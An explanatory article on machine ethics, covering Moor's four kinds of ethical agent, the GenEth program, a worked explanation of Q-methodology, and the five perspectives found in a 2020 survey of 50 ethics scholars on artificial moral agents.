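# What ethicists think about artificial morality: surveys and the groups of views they find

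## What is artificial morality, and what do ethicists dispute about it?

Artificial morality is the attempt to give machines the capacity to make moral judgements and act on them. The machine may be software without a body, or a robot, such as a care robot that has to choose between reminding a patient about her medicine once more and respecting her refusal. Machine ethics is the research field that pursues this project and examines whether it is a good idea. Computer scientists and moral philosophers both work in the field, and they do not always distinguish the two terms. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), for instance, uses "artificial morality" as another name for the field, but it is clearer to use the term for the project.

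Artificial morality aims to produce an artificial moral agent, or AMA. In *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, which reports a 2020 survey of 50 ethics scholars, Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021) count any artificial system that displays some degree of moral reasoning as an AMA. Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, set a stricter standard, under which an agent is moral only if others can hold it accountable for what it does. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, avoided the difficulty of defining a moral agent by saying the field should aim to design agents that act as if they were moral agents. Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid the word "agent" and write "ethical machine". The looser definition from Martinho and colleagues is useful because a program can be called an AMA without deciding whether it is a moral agent in the full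 sense, which ethicists dispute.

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and, on the usual view, has to answer for it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A healthy adult is both. A baby is only a patient, because its parents can wrong it but it does nothing wrong by crying all night. The disputes over artificial morality are mostly about machines as agents, that is, about how they should treat people, rather than about machines as patients, such as whether people could wrong a robot by making it work for them.

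### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Writers on artificial morality often place machines on a scale that the philosopher James Moor devised. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) begins with ethical impact agents, which are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Almost any machine qualifies, including a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.

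Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's example is a device that warns pilots when the ground is near or another plane is on a collision path. It reliably does the right thing, but nothing in it represents harm or the value of the passengers' lives. Implicit agents can also be unethical, such as a computer that a virus has configured to send spam.

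An explicit ethical agent does its own ethical reasoning. It can pick out the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics and not merely according to it. He illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot is perhaps a modest real example. Martinho and colleagues describe it as running internal simulations of its possible actions to predict their moral consequences.

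Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements across many situations and can often justify them, but they have consciousness, intentionality (their thoughts are about things) and free will as well. Normal adult humans are the standard example, and no existing machine is a full ethical agent.

Moor recommended that researchers aim at explicit agents. He thought full agents might never exist, and that settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little". This goal lets engineers proceed without answering the question about consciousness, though not everyone will agree that the question can wait. Tolmeijer and colleagues also point out that Moor never defines what a moral agent is, so it is debatable whether an autopilot, for example, is an agent of any kind. Researchers still use the scale, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's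 AI Act.

### Three ways to build one, and a working example

The usual division of design approaches also comes from Allen, Smit and Wallach. In a top-down design, the builders write moral principles into the program, which applies them to each case. In a bottom-up design, the program learns how to act from examples or experience, without being given principles first. A hybrid design combines the two, for instance by fixing a framework of values and letting the program learn how to apply it in context.

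Top-down systems are predictable, but Tolmeijer and colleagues note that human moral knowledge is rarely precise enough to program, and that translating it into code can lose or distort it. Bottom-up systems may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike their training data.

GenEth is a program that learns principles from ethicists' verdicts on cases. A computer scientist and a philosopher designed it for dialogue with an ethicist (Anderson and Anderson 2014, *GenEth*). The ethicist enters a case with two possible actions and says which is preferable and which features matter. Each feature corresponds to a duty, such as minimising harm or respecting autonomy, and each action gets a whole number for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. GenEth then searches for a principle that reproduces all the verdicts. It starts from the most permissive principle, on which every action is as good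 as every other, and tightens it until it no longer supports any preference that the ethicist rejected. It does this through inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that infers logical rules from examples.

One of the Andersons' dilemmas is whether an automated system should take control of a car from its driver. In one case there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane; the right action is to leave the driver alone. In another the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the system should take over. Three duties matter here: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one gives (0, 0, 2) for the first case and (0, 2, −2) for the second. So in the second case the right action gains two points on lane-keeping and gives up two on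 autonomy. From these two cases GenEth derives that one action is preferable to another if

Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1),

where Δ is the first action's score on a duty minus the second's. Put roughly, a real gain in lane-keeping justifies overriding the driver, and without some such gain the system should keep its hands off. Four more cases produced a longer principle that also covers collisions, harm to persons and speeding, and that tolerates speeding when it may save a life.

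GenEth does not fit neatly into any one of the three approaches. It learns from cases, as a bottom-up system does, but it produces an explicit rule that a person can read and trace back to the verdicts it was based on.

To test the rules, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 questions from four domains: medication reminders, whether to press a patient who has refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, about 88%, and a majority never disagreed with it on any question. This figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because about 60% of the questions repeated cases from the program's training, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, agreement is still high, at 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. But the cases are simple, and the ethicists disagreed with the program most often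 in the treatment domain, which the Andersons consider the most ethically sensitive.

It is also unclear whether agreement is the right thing to measure. Moor thought that asking a machine to justify its decisions would be a more credible test than comparing them with human decisions, because people often disagree about ethics. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. If they are right, the extent of agreement among ethicists limits what machines may do, so it is important to know how far ethicists agree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that declining to act is itself a morally significant choice, and that it forgoes whatever good the machine would have done.

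### The four disputes

Martinho and colleagues reviewed the scholarly and popular literature on AMAs and based their survey on the four issues that came up in most of it.

The most basic dispute is whether anyone should develop such machines. Supporters expect increasingly autonomous systems to face difficult or ambiguous moral situations that their designers did not foresee, and they would rather those systems have some moral competence than none. Some add that the attempt is worth making even if it fails, because programming an ethical theory soon reveals where it is vague. Critics doubt that the project is permissible, feasible or necessary, and they worry that people who can build an ethical machine can also build an unethical one. Much of this disagreement depends on whether it would be enough to verify that machines are safe.

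People who accept the project still disagree on whether a program can capture morality at all, and on whether human morality is the right model for a machine. Those who would use human morality as the model still have to choose a theory. A consequentialist machine chooses the action with the best outcome, a deontological one follows rules or duties, and one built on virtue ethics tries to act as a person of good character would. The builder of one robot, writing in Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, thought that a consequentialist robot was within reach, but that it was much harder even to think about how to build one based on duties or virtues. That gives engineers a reason to start with consequences, but it is hardly evidence that consequentialism is true. Tolmeijer and colleagues also observe that there is no agreed standard for judging whether a machine has acted well, as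 there is for a thermostat, which should switch on at the set temperature.

The dispute closest to traditional philosophy is whether machines can be moral agents. If a moral agent must have free will or be able to bear responsibility, present machines appear not to qualify. Some philosophers ask why a machine should have to meet conditions modelled on human beings. A practical worry is that a company or an army might call its machine accountable to escape accountability itself. Some scholars would set the metaphysics aside and ask how far machines should take part in practices where people normally carry the responsibility.

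The remaining dispute is about the future role of AMAs. Writers most often mention medicine, war and transport. They also discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Projections about AGI are extreme, with machines either teaching us morality or destroying us. In 2021 Martinho and colleagues called this part of the debate quite speculative.

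### Why anyone wanted a survey

By 2020 there were many papers on each of these topics, but they could not show which opinions the same person tends to hold together. An author who argues that free will is unnecessary for moral agency has usually not said, in the same article, whether machines should follow logic or common sense, or whether AGI threatens human survival. The researchers who ran the survey expected this, and deliberately invited a mixed group of scholars who had written on some, but not all, of its topics.

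Counting papers for and against doesn't help much either. Reiter and colleagues sorted ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 by their stance on AMAs and found one that openly favoured developing them, two that clearly opposed it and seven that were neutral. The sample is small, and a single reviewer collected it. Even a much larger sample would be a poor measure of ethicists' views, because a scholar may write a balanced article while holding a firm opinion, and a prolific critic is counted once for every paper.

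An ethicist's position on one of the four disputes does not determine their position on the others. Someone can believe that machines will never be moral agents and still want them to be given moral rules as a precaution. Someone else can think that machine moral agency is possible and, for that reason, want nobody to build it. Many such combinations are logically consistent, and the only way to find out which ones ethicists hold is to ask them. A questionnaire that takes one topic at a time can miss these combinations, so Martinho and colleagues had participants rank statements on all four disputes against one another.

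### What has changed since 2020

Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 ethical machines for their 2020 review, some of which existed only as detailed specifications. A year later, Martinho and colleagues wrote that artificial moral agents "exist only in laboratories". This may not have changed much for purpose-built systems. Reiter and colleagues still describe prototypes that researchers generally test in controlled environments, although they cite a 2020 survey for this.

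General-purpose language models now answer moral questions for the public. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, write that models increasingly act as moral advisers and as autonomous agents that make ethical decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, describes one pattern in which the chatbot acts as a moral arbiter over spending, dating, drug use or careers, sometimes across more than two hundred exchanges. In these conversations, users ask whether they are doing the right thing and frequently adopt the answer as their own standard. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the judgements of models and people on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. The more people disagreed about a dilemma, the less closely the models matched their judgements, and these are presumably the dilemmas on which people most want advice.

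A chatbot that weighs up whether to end a friendship displays some degree of moral reasoning, so by the low bar it is an AMA. Its place on Moor's scale is less clear. Moor allowed that a machine might acquire ethical insight by training a neural network, which is roughly how language models acquire theirs. But his proposed test, persuasive justification, now looks too easy to pass, since these models readily produce persuasive prose. Snoswell and colleagues similarly think that existing evaluations may be inadequate because they focus on whether a model's verdicts match human ones. A 2026 paper in *Nature*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, argues that current tests do not prove moral competence, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works.

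Scholars answered the 2020 survey between June and December, about two years before ChatGPT brought such a system to a mass audience. When they ranked statements about AMAs, they were thinking of a few laboratory prototypes and many machines that did not yet exist.

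## How does Q-methodology turn individual opinions into groups?

The ranking exercise that Martinho and colleagues gave their scholars is part of Q-methodology, which then uses a statistical procedure to group people with similar rankings. The researchers learn from the rankings how many groups there are, instead of defining the groups beforehand. They must then work out what the members of each group have in common by looking at what they ranked high and low.

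### Correlating people instead of tests

Q-methodology began with a letter to *Nature*, *Technique of Factor Analysis* (Stephenson, 1935). Psychologists at the time used factor analysis to study mental tests. They gave many people a set of tests, calculated how strongly the results of each pair of tests correlated, and tried to explain all the correlations with a few underlying factors, such as general intelligence. Stephenson proposed correlating people instead of tests. A number of people would each rate the same collection of items, such as essays, pictures or traits. A factor would then be a pattern of judgement that several people share, rather than an ability that several tests draw on.

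Watts and Stenner (2009) explain that analysing the rows of a table of test results instead of its columns is legitimate only if the whole table uses a single unit of measurement, which is rarely the case. In a table of people's heights, incomes and exam marks, for example, converting the heights from centimetres to metres would change the correlation between two people's rows, although neither person had changed. Ranking avoids this problem because every number in the table then measures how strongly a person feels about one statement compared with the others.

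### From a literature to a pack of cards

A study starts from the concourse, the full collection of statements on a topic. The concourse is in principle endless, so researchers gather what they can from interviews, articles, broadcasts and online discussions, and keep statements of opinion rather than fact. *A Primer on Q Methodology* (Brown, 1993) mentions studies that used newspaper cartoons and country music instead of sentences.

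The researchers then reduce the concourse to a set that one person can rank, typically 40 to 80 statements. Truijens and van Exel (2019), in *Views on deceased organ donation in the Netherlands*, collected 350 statements, using theories of health behaviour as a checklist to cover every aspect of the decision to register as a donor. They deleted redundant, unclear or irrelevant statements, which left 47, and arrived at 43 after two rounds of piloting. Researchers also often use a grid of categories. For example, if a debate involves two kinds of issue and three schools of thought, taking eight statements from each of the six combinations gives a balanced set of 48. Brown warns against taking such categories too seriously, since a statement may mean something different to the person sorting it than to the researcher who categorised it. The selection still matters, because a viewpoint is unlikely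 to emerge if the statements that would express it are missing.

Researchers choose participants for the variety of their views, not to represent the population. For the organ donation study, an agency recruited 30 people who differed in age, gender, education and religion. Researchers may need help finding participants who are specialists. For *Different roles of electromagnetic field experts when giving policy advice*, Spruijt, Knol and colleagues (2015) asked the 50 most published authors on electromagnetic fields and health to nominate others. This produced 97 names, and 32 experts took part. A sample of 32 is normal for a Q study; according to Brown, samples rarely exceed 50 even in studies of public opinion.

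### Sorting

Each participant gets the statements on cards or on a screen, with instructions to rank them, for example from most disagree to most agree. Participants usually start by sorting the cards into three piles for agreement, disagreement and neutrality. They then place the cards on a grid with a fixed number of spaces in each column, few at the ends and more in the middle. In *Differences in the perceived role of the healthcare provider* (Honey, Bryant and colleagues, 2013), 52 healthcare workers took an average of 20 minutes to sort 36 statements about lifestyle advice. Afterwards, participants explain their choices, at least for the cards at the two ends.

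The grid forces participants to compare statements. On an ordinary questionnaire, someone can strongly agree with everything, but here they can only move one statement up by moving another down. So a person may give a statement a −1 without rejecting it, because they agree more with the statements they ranked higher.

Suppose that four people sort five invented statements on a grid with a single space in each column, from −2 to +2:

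| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cem | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines that act near people need careful testing. | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2. Machines should weigh moral reasons for themselves. | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3. Philosophers should help to design machines. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Only people should make moral decisions. | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5. Morality is a matter of taste. | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

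Each column of numbers is one Q-sort, that is, one participant's complete ranking.

### Measuring how alike two people are

The next step is to correlate every pair of Q-sorts. When everyone uses the same grid, the correlation is

r = 1 − Σd² / 2S,

where d is the difference between two people's scores on a statement, Σd² is the sum of the squared differences, and S is the sum of the squared grid values. In this case S = 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. Ann and Ben are one place apart on four of the statements, so Σd² = 4 and r = 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. Two identical sorts have a correlation of 1, and two sorts that are mirror images have a correlation of −1.

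The formula is a simplified form of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If x and y are two people's scores and S is the sum of each person's squared scores, then Σ(x − y)² = 2S − 2Σxy, so r equals Σxy/S. This is the usual correlation for scores that average zero and have the same spread, and the forced grid guarantees both conditions. The grid also makes someone who tends to give extreme answers look the same as a milder person with the same priorities.

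All six correlations are:

| | Ann | Ben | Cem | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Cem | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dee | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |

Ann and Ben form one group, and Cem and Dee form another. These groups are easy to see with four people, but 50 people make 1,225 pairs to compare, and the groups are seldom so clear.

Some correlation will arise by chance. Brown gives a rough standard error of 1/√N, where N is the number of statements, and treats a correlation as substantial if it is at least 2 to 2.5 times that error. With 20 statements, the threshold is about 0.44 to 0.56. With five, even the lower threshold is about 0.9, which is one reason real studies use more statements.

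### Extracting factors

A factor in a Q study is a pattern of ranking that several participants share. A participant's loading on a factor is the correlation between their Q-sort and that factor, from −1 to 1. Researchers usually extract factors from the table of correlations in one of two ways.

Principal component analysis finds the pattern, called a component, that accounts for the most variation across all the sorts, then the one that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it accounts for. An eigenvalue of 1 equals the variation in one participant's sort. In the toy case the eigenvalues are 2.28, 1.67, 0.05 and 0. The first two components account for nearly 99% of the variation, so an analyst can ignore the rest.

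Centroid extraction is older and relies on simple addition. Roughly, a person's loading on the first factor depends on the sum of their correlations with everyone. Stephenson, in *Factor Analysis*, a guide to doing the calculation by hand, thought a slide rule was sufficient. Akhtar-Danesh (2016), in *An Overview of the Statistical Techniques in Q Methodology*, describes centroid extraction as an approximation to principal axis factoring, which analyses only the variation each sort shares with the others, whereas principal components analysis uses all of it.

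Many Q researchers still prefer the centroid method. They argue mainly that it has no single correct solution, which leaves them free to look at the data from whatever angle theory suggests. Akhtar-Danesh replies that every extraction method allows this freedom. That seems right, since one can rotate any set of factors in infinitely many ways. The choice may not matter much in practice. Zabala and Pascual (2016), in *Bootstrapping Q Methodology to Improve the Understanding of Human Perspectives*, write that centroid extraction and principal components give similar results. The organ donation study used centroid extraction, while the studies of healthcare workers, electromagnetic field experts and ethicists used principal components.

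Deciding how many factors to keep is harder. One convention is to keep those with eigenvalues above 1, which account for more of the variation than a single participant's sort would. Another is to keep those that at least two or three participants clearly represent. Honey and colleagues found eight factors with eigenvalues above 1, but the largest accounted for 41% of the variation and none of the others for more than 7%. They kept five after comparing the factors with participants' comments and earlier interviews, though another team might reasonably have chosen four.

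### Rotation

Newly extracted factors are usually difficult to interpret, as the toy case shows:

| | Component 1, unrotated | Component 2, unrotated | Factor A, rotated | Factor B, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.91 | −0.41 |
| Cem | −0.93 | 0.33 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Dee | −0.77 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

Before rotation, Ben and Dee both load quite strongly on both components, and no column corresponds to a group. If we plot each person as a point, with the two loadings as coordinates, rotation turns the axes without moving the points. People who were close together therefore stay close together, and the two factors together account for exactly as much variation as before.

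Varimax rotation turns the axes to the angle at which the squared loadings on each factor vary the most. High loadings become higher and low ones lower, so each person tends to belong clearly to one factor. Here we turn the axes by about 32 degrees and reverse one of them. Factor A then represents Ann and Ben, and factor B represents Cem and Dee.

The alternative is to turn the axes by hand. Brown did this in a worked example with ten opinions about what Q-methodology is, nine of which he had sorted on behalf of other people. He suspected that two of the sorts were related, so he turned the axes by about 70 degrees until one of them passed between the two. He considers this a legitimate way to explore a hunch. Akhtar-Danesh objects that a researcher can keep turning until something convincing appears, and that a colleague with the same data may be convinced by something else. In Brown's example,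 varimax would have led to essentially the same result. When the two methods differ, varimax has the advantage that anyone can repeat it, though this does not make its angle the only reasonable one.

### From loadings to a model ranking

The analyst next selects the defining sorts, the Q-sorts that match one factor closely enough to help describe it. Researchers call this flagging, and software usually applies two conditions. The loading f must be statistically significant, which at the 5% level means larger than 1.96/√N for N statements, and f² must be greater than the sum of the person's squared loadings on all the other factors. With 36 statements, the significance threshold is 0.33, or 0.43 at the stricter 1% level that Honey and colleagues used. With the five statements in the toy case, it is 0.88, and all four people pass. Someone who loads about equally on two factors fails the second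 condition and does not affect the description of either. Researchers sometimes add or remove flags by hand.

Defining sorts do not all count equally. The weight of a sort with loading f is

w = f / (1 − f²),

which rises steeply as f approaches 1. In Brown's example a sort with a loading of 0.93 has a weight of 6.88, and one with a loading of 0.82 has a weight of only 2.50. In the toy case the weights, from the unrounded loadings, are about 20 for Ann and 5 for Ben. Statement 1 thus gets a total of 20 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 45 on factor A, and the five totals are 45, 30, 0, −30 and −45. On factor B Cem has a weight of about 15 and Dee about 25, and the totals are 65, −80, 0, 55 and −40.

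Putting the totals back on the grid in order of size gives the factor array, the single model ranking that represents a factor. It is (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) for factor A and (2, −2, 0, 1, −1) for factor B. These match Ann's and Dee's sorts because each outweighs the only other member of their group. In a larger study, the array may not match any participant's ranking.

A further formula estimates how reliable the array is. For p defining sorts it is

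reliability = 0.8p / (1 + 0.8(p − 1)).

The 0.8 is the correlation Q researchers customarily expect between two sorts by the same person on different occasions. The formula gives 0.80 for one defining sort, 0.89 for two, 0.92 for three and 0.98 for ten. The formula doesn't measure how closely the members of this group agree or test whether 0.8 is right for the topic, so a high figure mostly means that the group has several members.

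The reliability is important for determining whether two factors really differ on a statement. The analyst rescales each factor's totals to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of a rescaled score is then √(1 − reliability), and the standard error of the difference between factors A and B is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). In the usual test, given by Zabala and Pascual, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. In the toy case, this threshold is 0.92. The two factors differ by more than 1.5 on statements 2 and 4, which are therefore distinguishing statements. They differ by less than 0.7 on the other three, which are consensus statements.

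### Interpretation

After the calculation, the researchers interpret each factor, looking mainly at the statements at the two ends of the array, the distinguishing statements and the participants' comments. Ann and Ben seem to want machines that can reason morally, while Cem and Dee want people to keep moral decisions for themselves. All four want careful testing. Statement 3 is a consensus statement, but it is harder to interpret because, as Zabala and Pascual point out, people may also give similar scores to a statement because it is ambiguous or touches on a taboo.

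The comments can be essential for interpreting scores that might otherwise look careless. In one of the four viewpoints that Truijens and van Exel found, the top score goes both to the statement that organ donation does not go with one's religion and to the statement that it is a good deed. People with this view explained in interviews that the body is borrowed and has to be returned intact, but that a donor passes on the gift of life. They described the conflict as a paradox or a personal challenge.

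Sometimes a factor has no good interpretation. Honey and colleagues found a fifth factor that was inconsistent about whether lifestyle change is worthwhile at all, and they could not tell whether its members were ambivalent or had just not engaged with the task. The procedure produces an array in either case, so a factor is not necessarily a considered position.

### Why the method cannot count

An ordinary poll uses a sample meant to represent a population to estimate how many people would give each answer. It might find that 60% of ethicists favour moral machines but miss how that opinion combines with their others. A Q study can show that a viewpoint exists and how its parts fit together, but not how common it is, which Brown calls "a matter of nose-counting best left to surveys".

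This limitation arises because researchers recruit for variety, so the size of a group partly depends on whom they invited. Three more people who sorted exactly as Ann did would enlarge her group without changing the ranking that represents it. Because that ranking doesn't depend on the group's size, a few dozen participants can be enough.

Spruijt and colleagues report that 13 of their 32 experts were "early warners", who wanted precautionary measures, and that this factor explained 18% of the variance. Neither figure estimates the share of all experts who are early warners, because the sample was deliberately mixed and the 18% describes variation in the rankings rather than a proportion of experts.

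A Q study can also miss viewpoints. Brown is fully confident that the viewpoints a study finds are real, but he accepts that it provides no evidence about others it may have missed. A view that only one participant holds will normally disappear, because researchers keep a factor only if it has at least two or three defining sorts. The list of viewpoints is therefore best read as a minimum. Finding out how many people hold each viewpoint would take a separate survey with a representative sample, so Martinho and colleagues do not claim that the sizes of their five groups reflect the distribution of opinion among ethicists.

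## What did the 2020 survey of ethicists ask and find?

Martinho and colleagues collected opinions before they recruited any participants. They searched Google, Google Scholar and two academic databases for phrases such as "artificial moral agents" and "moral machines", and took 203 statements from the results. Of these, 167 came from 44 scholarly articles and 36 came from 17 popular articles in outlets such as *Scientific American* and *Philosophy Now*. They then assigned each statement to one of the four disputes about AMAs.

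The researchers cut the 203 statements to 45, aiming for a wide range of positions, clear wording and no repetition. They made small edits to keep the statements neutral and within the survey software's character limit. Of the 45 statements, 14 concern development, 18 design, 8 moral agency and 5 the future. Because design has more than twice as many statements as moral agency, and the correlation between two rankings treats all statements alike, two scholars who agree about design but not about moral agency may appear more similar than they would consider themselves.

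From June to December 2020, Martinho and colleagues sent 277 invitations to scholars with at least one publication in AI ethics. They started with scholars whose articles they had already found, so some participants may well have ranked sentences from their own papers. They promised anonymity, said the survey would take about 20 minutes, and compared it to reading a very condensed literature review. Fifty people completed it, a response rate of about 18%.

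Each participant placed the 45 statements on a grid with 11 columns, from −5 for the strongest disagreement to +5 for the strongest agreement. The columns had 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 spaces, according to the lead researcher's dissertation (Martins Martinho Bessa 2022, *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). Participants could therefore give only six statements a score of −5 or +5, and the researchers asked them to explain those six choices in writing.

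### The five perspectives

The researchers extracted the factors by principal component analysis and rotated them by varimax. The software automatically flagged the sorts that defined each factor. With 45 statements, a sort's loading normally has to exceed about 0.29 to be flagged. Martinho and colleagues compared how the defining sorts were distributed under several numbers of factors. They chose five because it was the lowest number at which every factor had at least three defining sorts and only one had exactly three.

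It is unclear why this rule should favour five factors, since with fewer factors each would presumably have more defining sorts. The rule is easier to understand if the researchers wanted to separate as many viewpoints as possible without basing any of them on only one or two people. The Q-methodology discussion post *loadings based factor retention criteria and some new alternatives* (2016) also points out that such rules are circular, because the loadings depend on the rotation, and the rotation depends on how many factors the analyst has already extracted. The usual criteria listed in Zabala's *qmethod* (2014) include a compromise between complexity and interpretability, which is a matter of judgement.

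| Perspective | In one line | Defining sorts | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine ethics as the way forward | Moral machines are unavoidable, and building them will help us understand morality. | 13 | 13% |
| 2. Ethical verification | It is enough to verify that machines are transparent, accountable and predictable. | 9 | 13% |
| 3. Morally uncertain machines | Machines need human values and some doubt about morality, or they may threaten our existence. | 8 | 14% |
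| 4. Human exceptionalism | Machines lack the understanding and free will that moral agency requires. | 9 | 12% |
| 5. Machine objectivism | Logical machines can be better moral agents than people. | 3 | 5% |

To describe each perspective, the researchers focused particularly on statements that one group ranked higher or lower than all the others did. According to Martins Martinho Bessa, the rule of thumb was a difference of at least two places on the grid.

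Of the 50 participants, 42 had sorts that defined a factor. The other eight either matched no factor closely enough or were divided between several. Together the factors account for 57% of the variation in the rankings, so much of what these scholars think is particular to each of them. Perspective 3 accounts for the largest share although it has only eight defining sorts, because the percentage reflects the loadings of all 50 participants, and someone who mainly belongs to another group may still agree with much of it. Perspective 5 accounts for the smallest share and has the fewest defining sorts, so its array is based on only three people.

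### Two camps

Some of the five perspectives are much more alike than others. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, but each perspective's array is an average of a few people's rankings, and those people usually load slightly on the other factors too, so two arrays can be quite similar.

All five arrays use the same grid, so we can correlate them in the same way as individual Q-sorts. The squared scores in each array add up to 360. For Perspectives 2 and 4 the squared differences add up to 298, so the correlation is 1 − 298/720, or 0.59. Doing this for every pair of the arrays that Martinho and colleagues published gives the following table:

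| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Way forward | 1 | 0.20 | 0.57 | −0.07 | 0.51 |
| 2. Verification | 0.20 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 3. Moral uncertainty | 0.57 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 4. Human exceptionalism | −0.07 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 1 | −0.11 |
| 5. Machine objectivism | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.11 | 1 |

Q software normally reports such correlations too, but Zabala explains that it calculates them from unrounded scores, so its figures may differ slightly.

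Perspectives 1, 3 and 5 form a camp that broadly favours giving machines morals, while perspectives 2 and 4 form a sceptical camp. The average correlation between two perspectives is 0.50 if they are in the same camp and 0.10 if they are not. By Brown's rule of thumb, a correlation based on 45 statements is substantial if it exceeds roughly 0.30 to 0.37. Three pairs of perspectives are clearly above this range, and the perspectives in each pair belong to the same camp.

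The boundary between the camps is weakest at Perspective 3, which correlates almost as strongly with the sceptics of Perspective 2 (0.31) as with Perspective 5 (0.35). The camps are also far from being opposites, since the lowest correlation between them is −0.11 and opposite views would have a correlation close to −1. Scholars in different camps disagree strongly on some statements but agree on enough others to roughly offset the disagreement.

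Only three statements divide the camps exactly, with positive scores on one side and negative scores on the other:

| Statement (12 and 17 shortened) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12. We need machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding" rather than full ethical agents. | −3 | 3 | −2 | 4 | −3 |
| 14. "Ethics cannot be reduced to a computational algorithm." | −4 | 5 | −4 | 5 | −3 |
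| 17. Building societal preferences into machines is the wrong approach, because it derives an ought from an is. | −3 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −2 |

Statement 14 divides them most sharply. It makes sense that statement 12 would go with it, because someone who thinks that no program can capture ethics has a reason to settle for machines that are safe and obey the law. But someone who believes that ethics is computable could still prefer a machine that just follows the law, perhaps because it would be easier to inspect.

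Statement 17 concerns designs that learn from people's preferences. Martinho and colleagues give the example of the Moral Machine experiment, in which people online said whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The objection is that what most people would choose does not show what the car ought to do. Of the two camps, only the sceptical one accepts this objection.

The camps disagree more about the is-ought objection than about letting machines follow public opinion, which no perspective favors. Statement 27, which recommends using societal preferences to resolve ethical dilemmas, scores 0 in Perspectives 1 and 3, −1 in Perspectives 2 and 4, and −5 in Perspective 5. The machine objectivists oppose the method most strongly, even though they reject the is-ought objection to it.

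The arrays also show how the perspectives within each camp differ. Perspectives 1 and 3 differ most over the statement that machines should be fundamentally uncertain about morality, which scores −5 in Perspective 1 and +4 in Perspective 3. This statement accounts for about a quarter of the total squared difference between them. Perspectives 1 and 5 differ most over the statement that machines capable of ethical reasoning are unavoidable, which scores +5 in Perspective 1 and −2 in Perspective 5.

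Among the sceptics, Perspectives 2 and 4 differ most over two statements that computers cannot be moral agents, one because they lack conceptual understanding and the other because they lack free will. Both statements have negative scores in Perspective 2 and scores of +5 and +4 in Perspective 4. Together they account for a third of the total squared difference between the two sets of scores. The two groups have similar views on what to do about moral machines, but Perspective 2 does not depend on the claim that a machine could never be a moral agent.

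### What all five perspectives share

Six of the 45 statements fall on the same side of the grid in all five arrays:

| Statement (shortened) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10. Safety features, codes of conduct, certification and limits on where machines operate are enough to ensure that they will not hurt people. | −4 | −2 | −5 | −4 | −3 |
| 6. Nobody can know what machines will do in new situations, so moral competence is needed to govern them. | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
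| 15. Ethical design should go beyond prohibiting unethical behaviour. | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 16. Machines should have a theory of mind, to infer the goals and desires of others. | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 37. Some artificial systems may have too much agency to count as simple tools. | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 42. Machines are a long way from replacing human judgement in difficult moral situations. | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

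All five groups reject statement 10 and accept the other five, although a score of +1 is weak evidence of agreement because the grid has 19 positive places to fill.

The rejection of statement 10 is perhaps the most surprising result, since the survey was partly about whether verified safety would be enough. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statement claims that safety measures *ensure* that machines will not hurt people, which is a lot to expect. One scholar in Perspective 1 compared them to improvements in air travel, which have made accidents very rare but have not eliminated them. Someone could reject the statement for this reason and still think that safety measures make moral reasoning in machines unnecessary.

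The groups agree that the usual precautions are insufficient, but disagree on what is missing. A scholar in Perspective 3 thought the precautions might be adequate for basic product safety, but not for the subtle and pervasive effects that AI already has on society. One in Perspective 5 objected that most people cannot understand the precautions, and expected large technology companies to do their best to escape their moral responsibilities.

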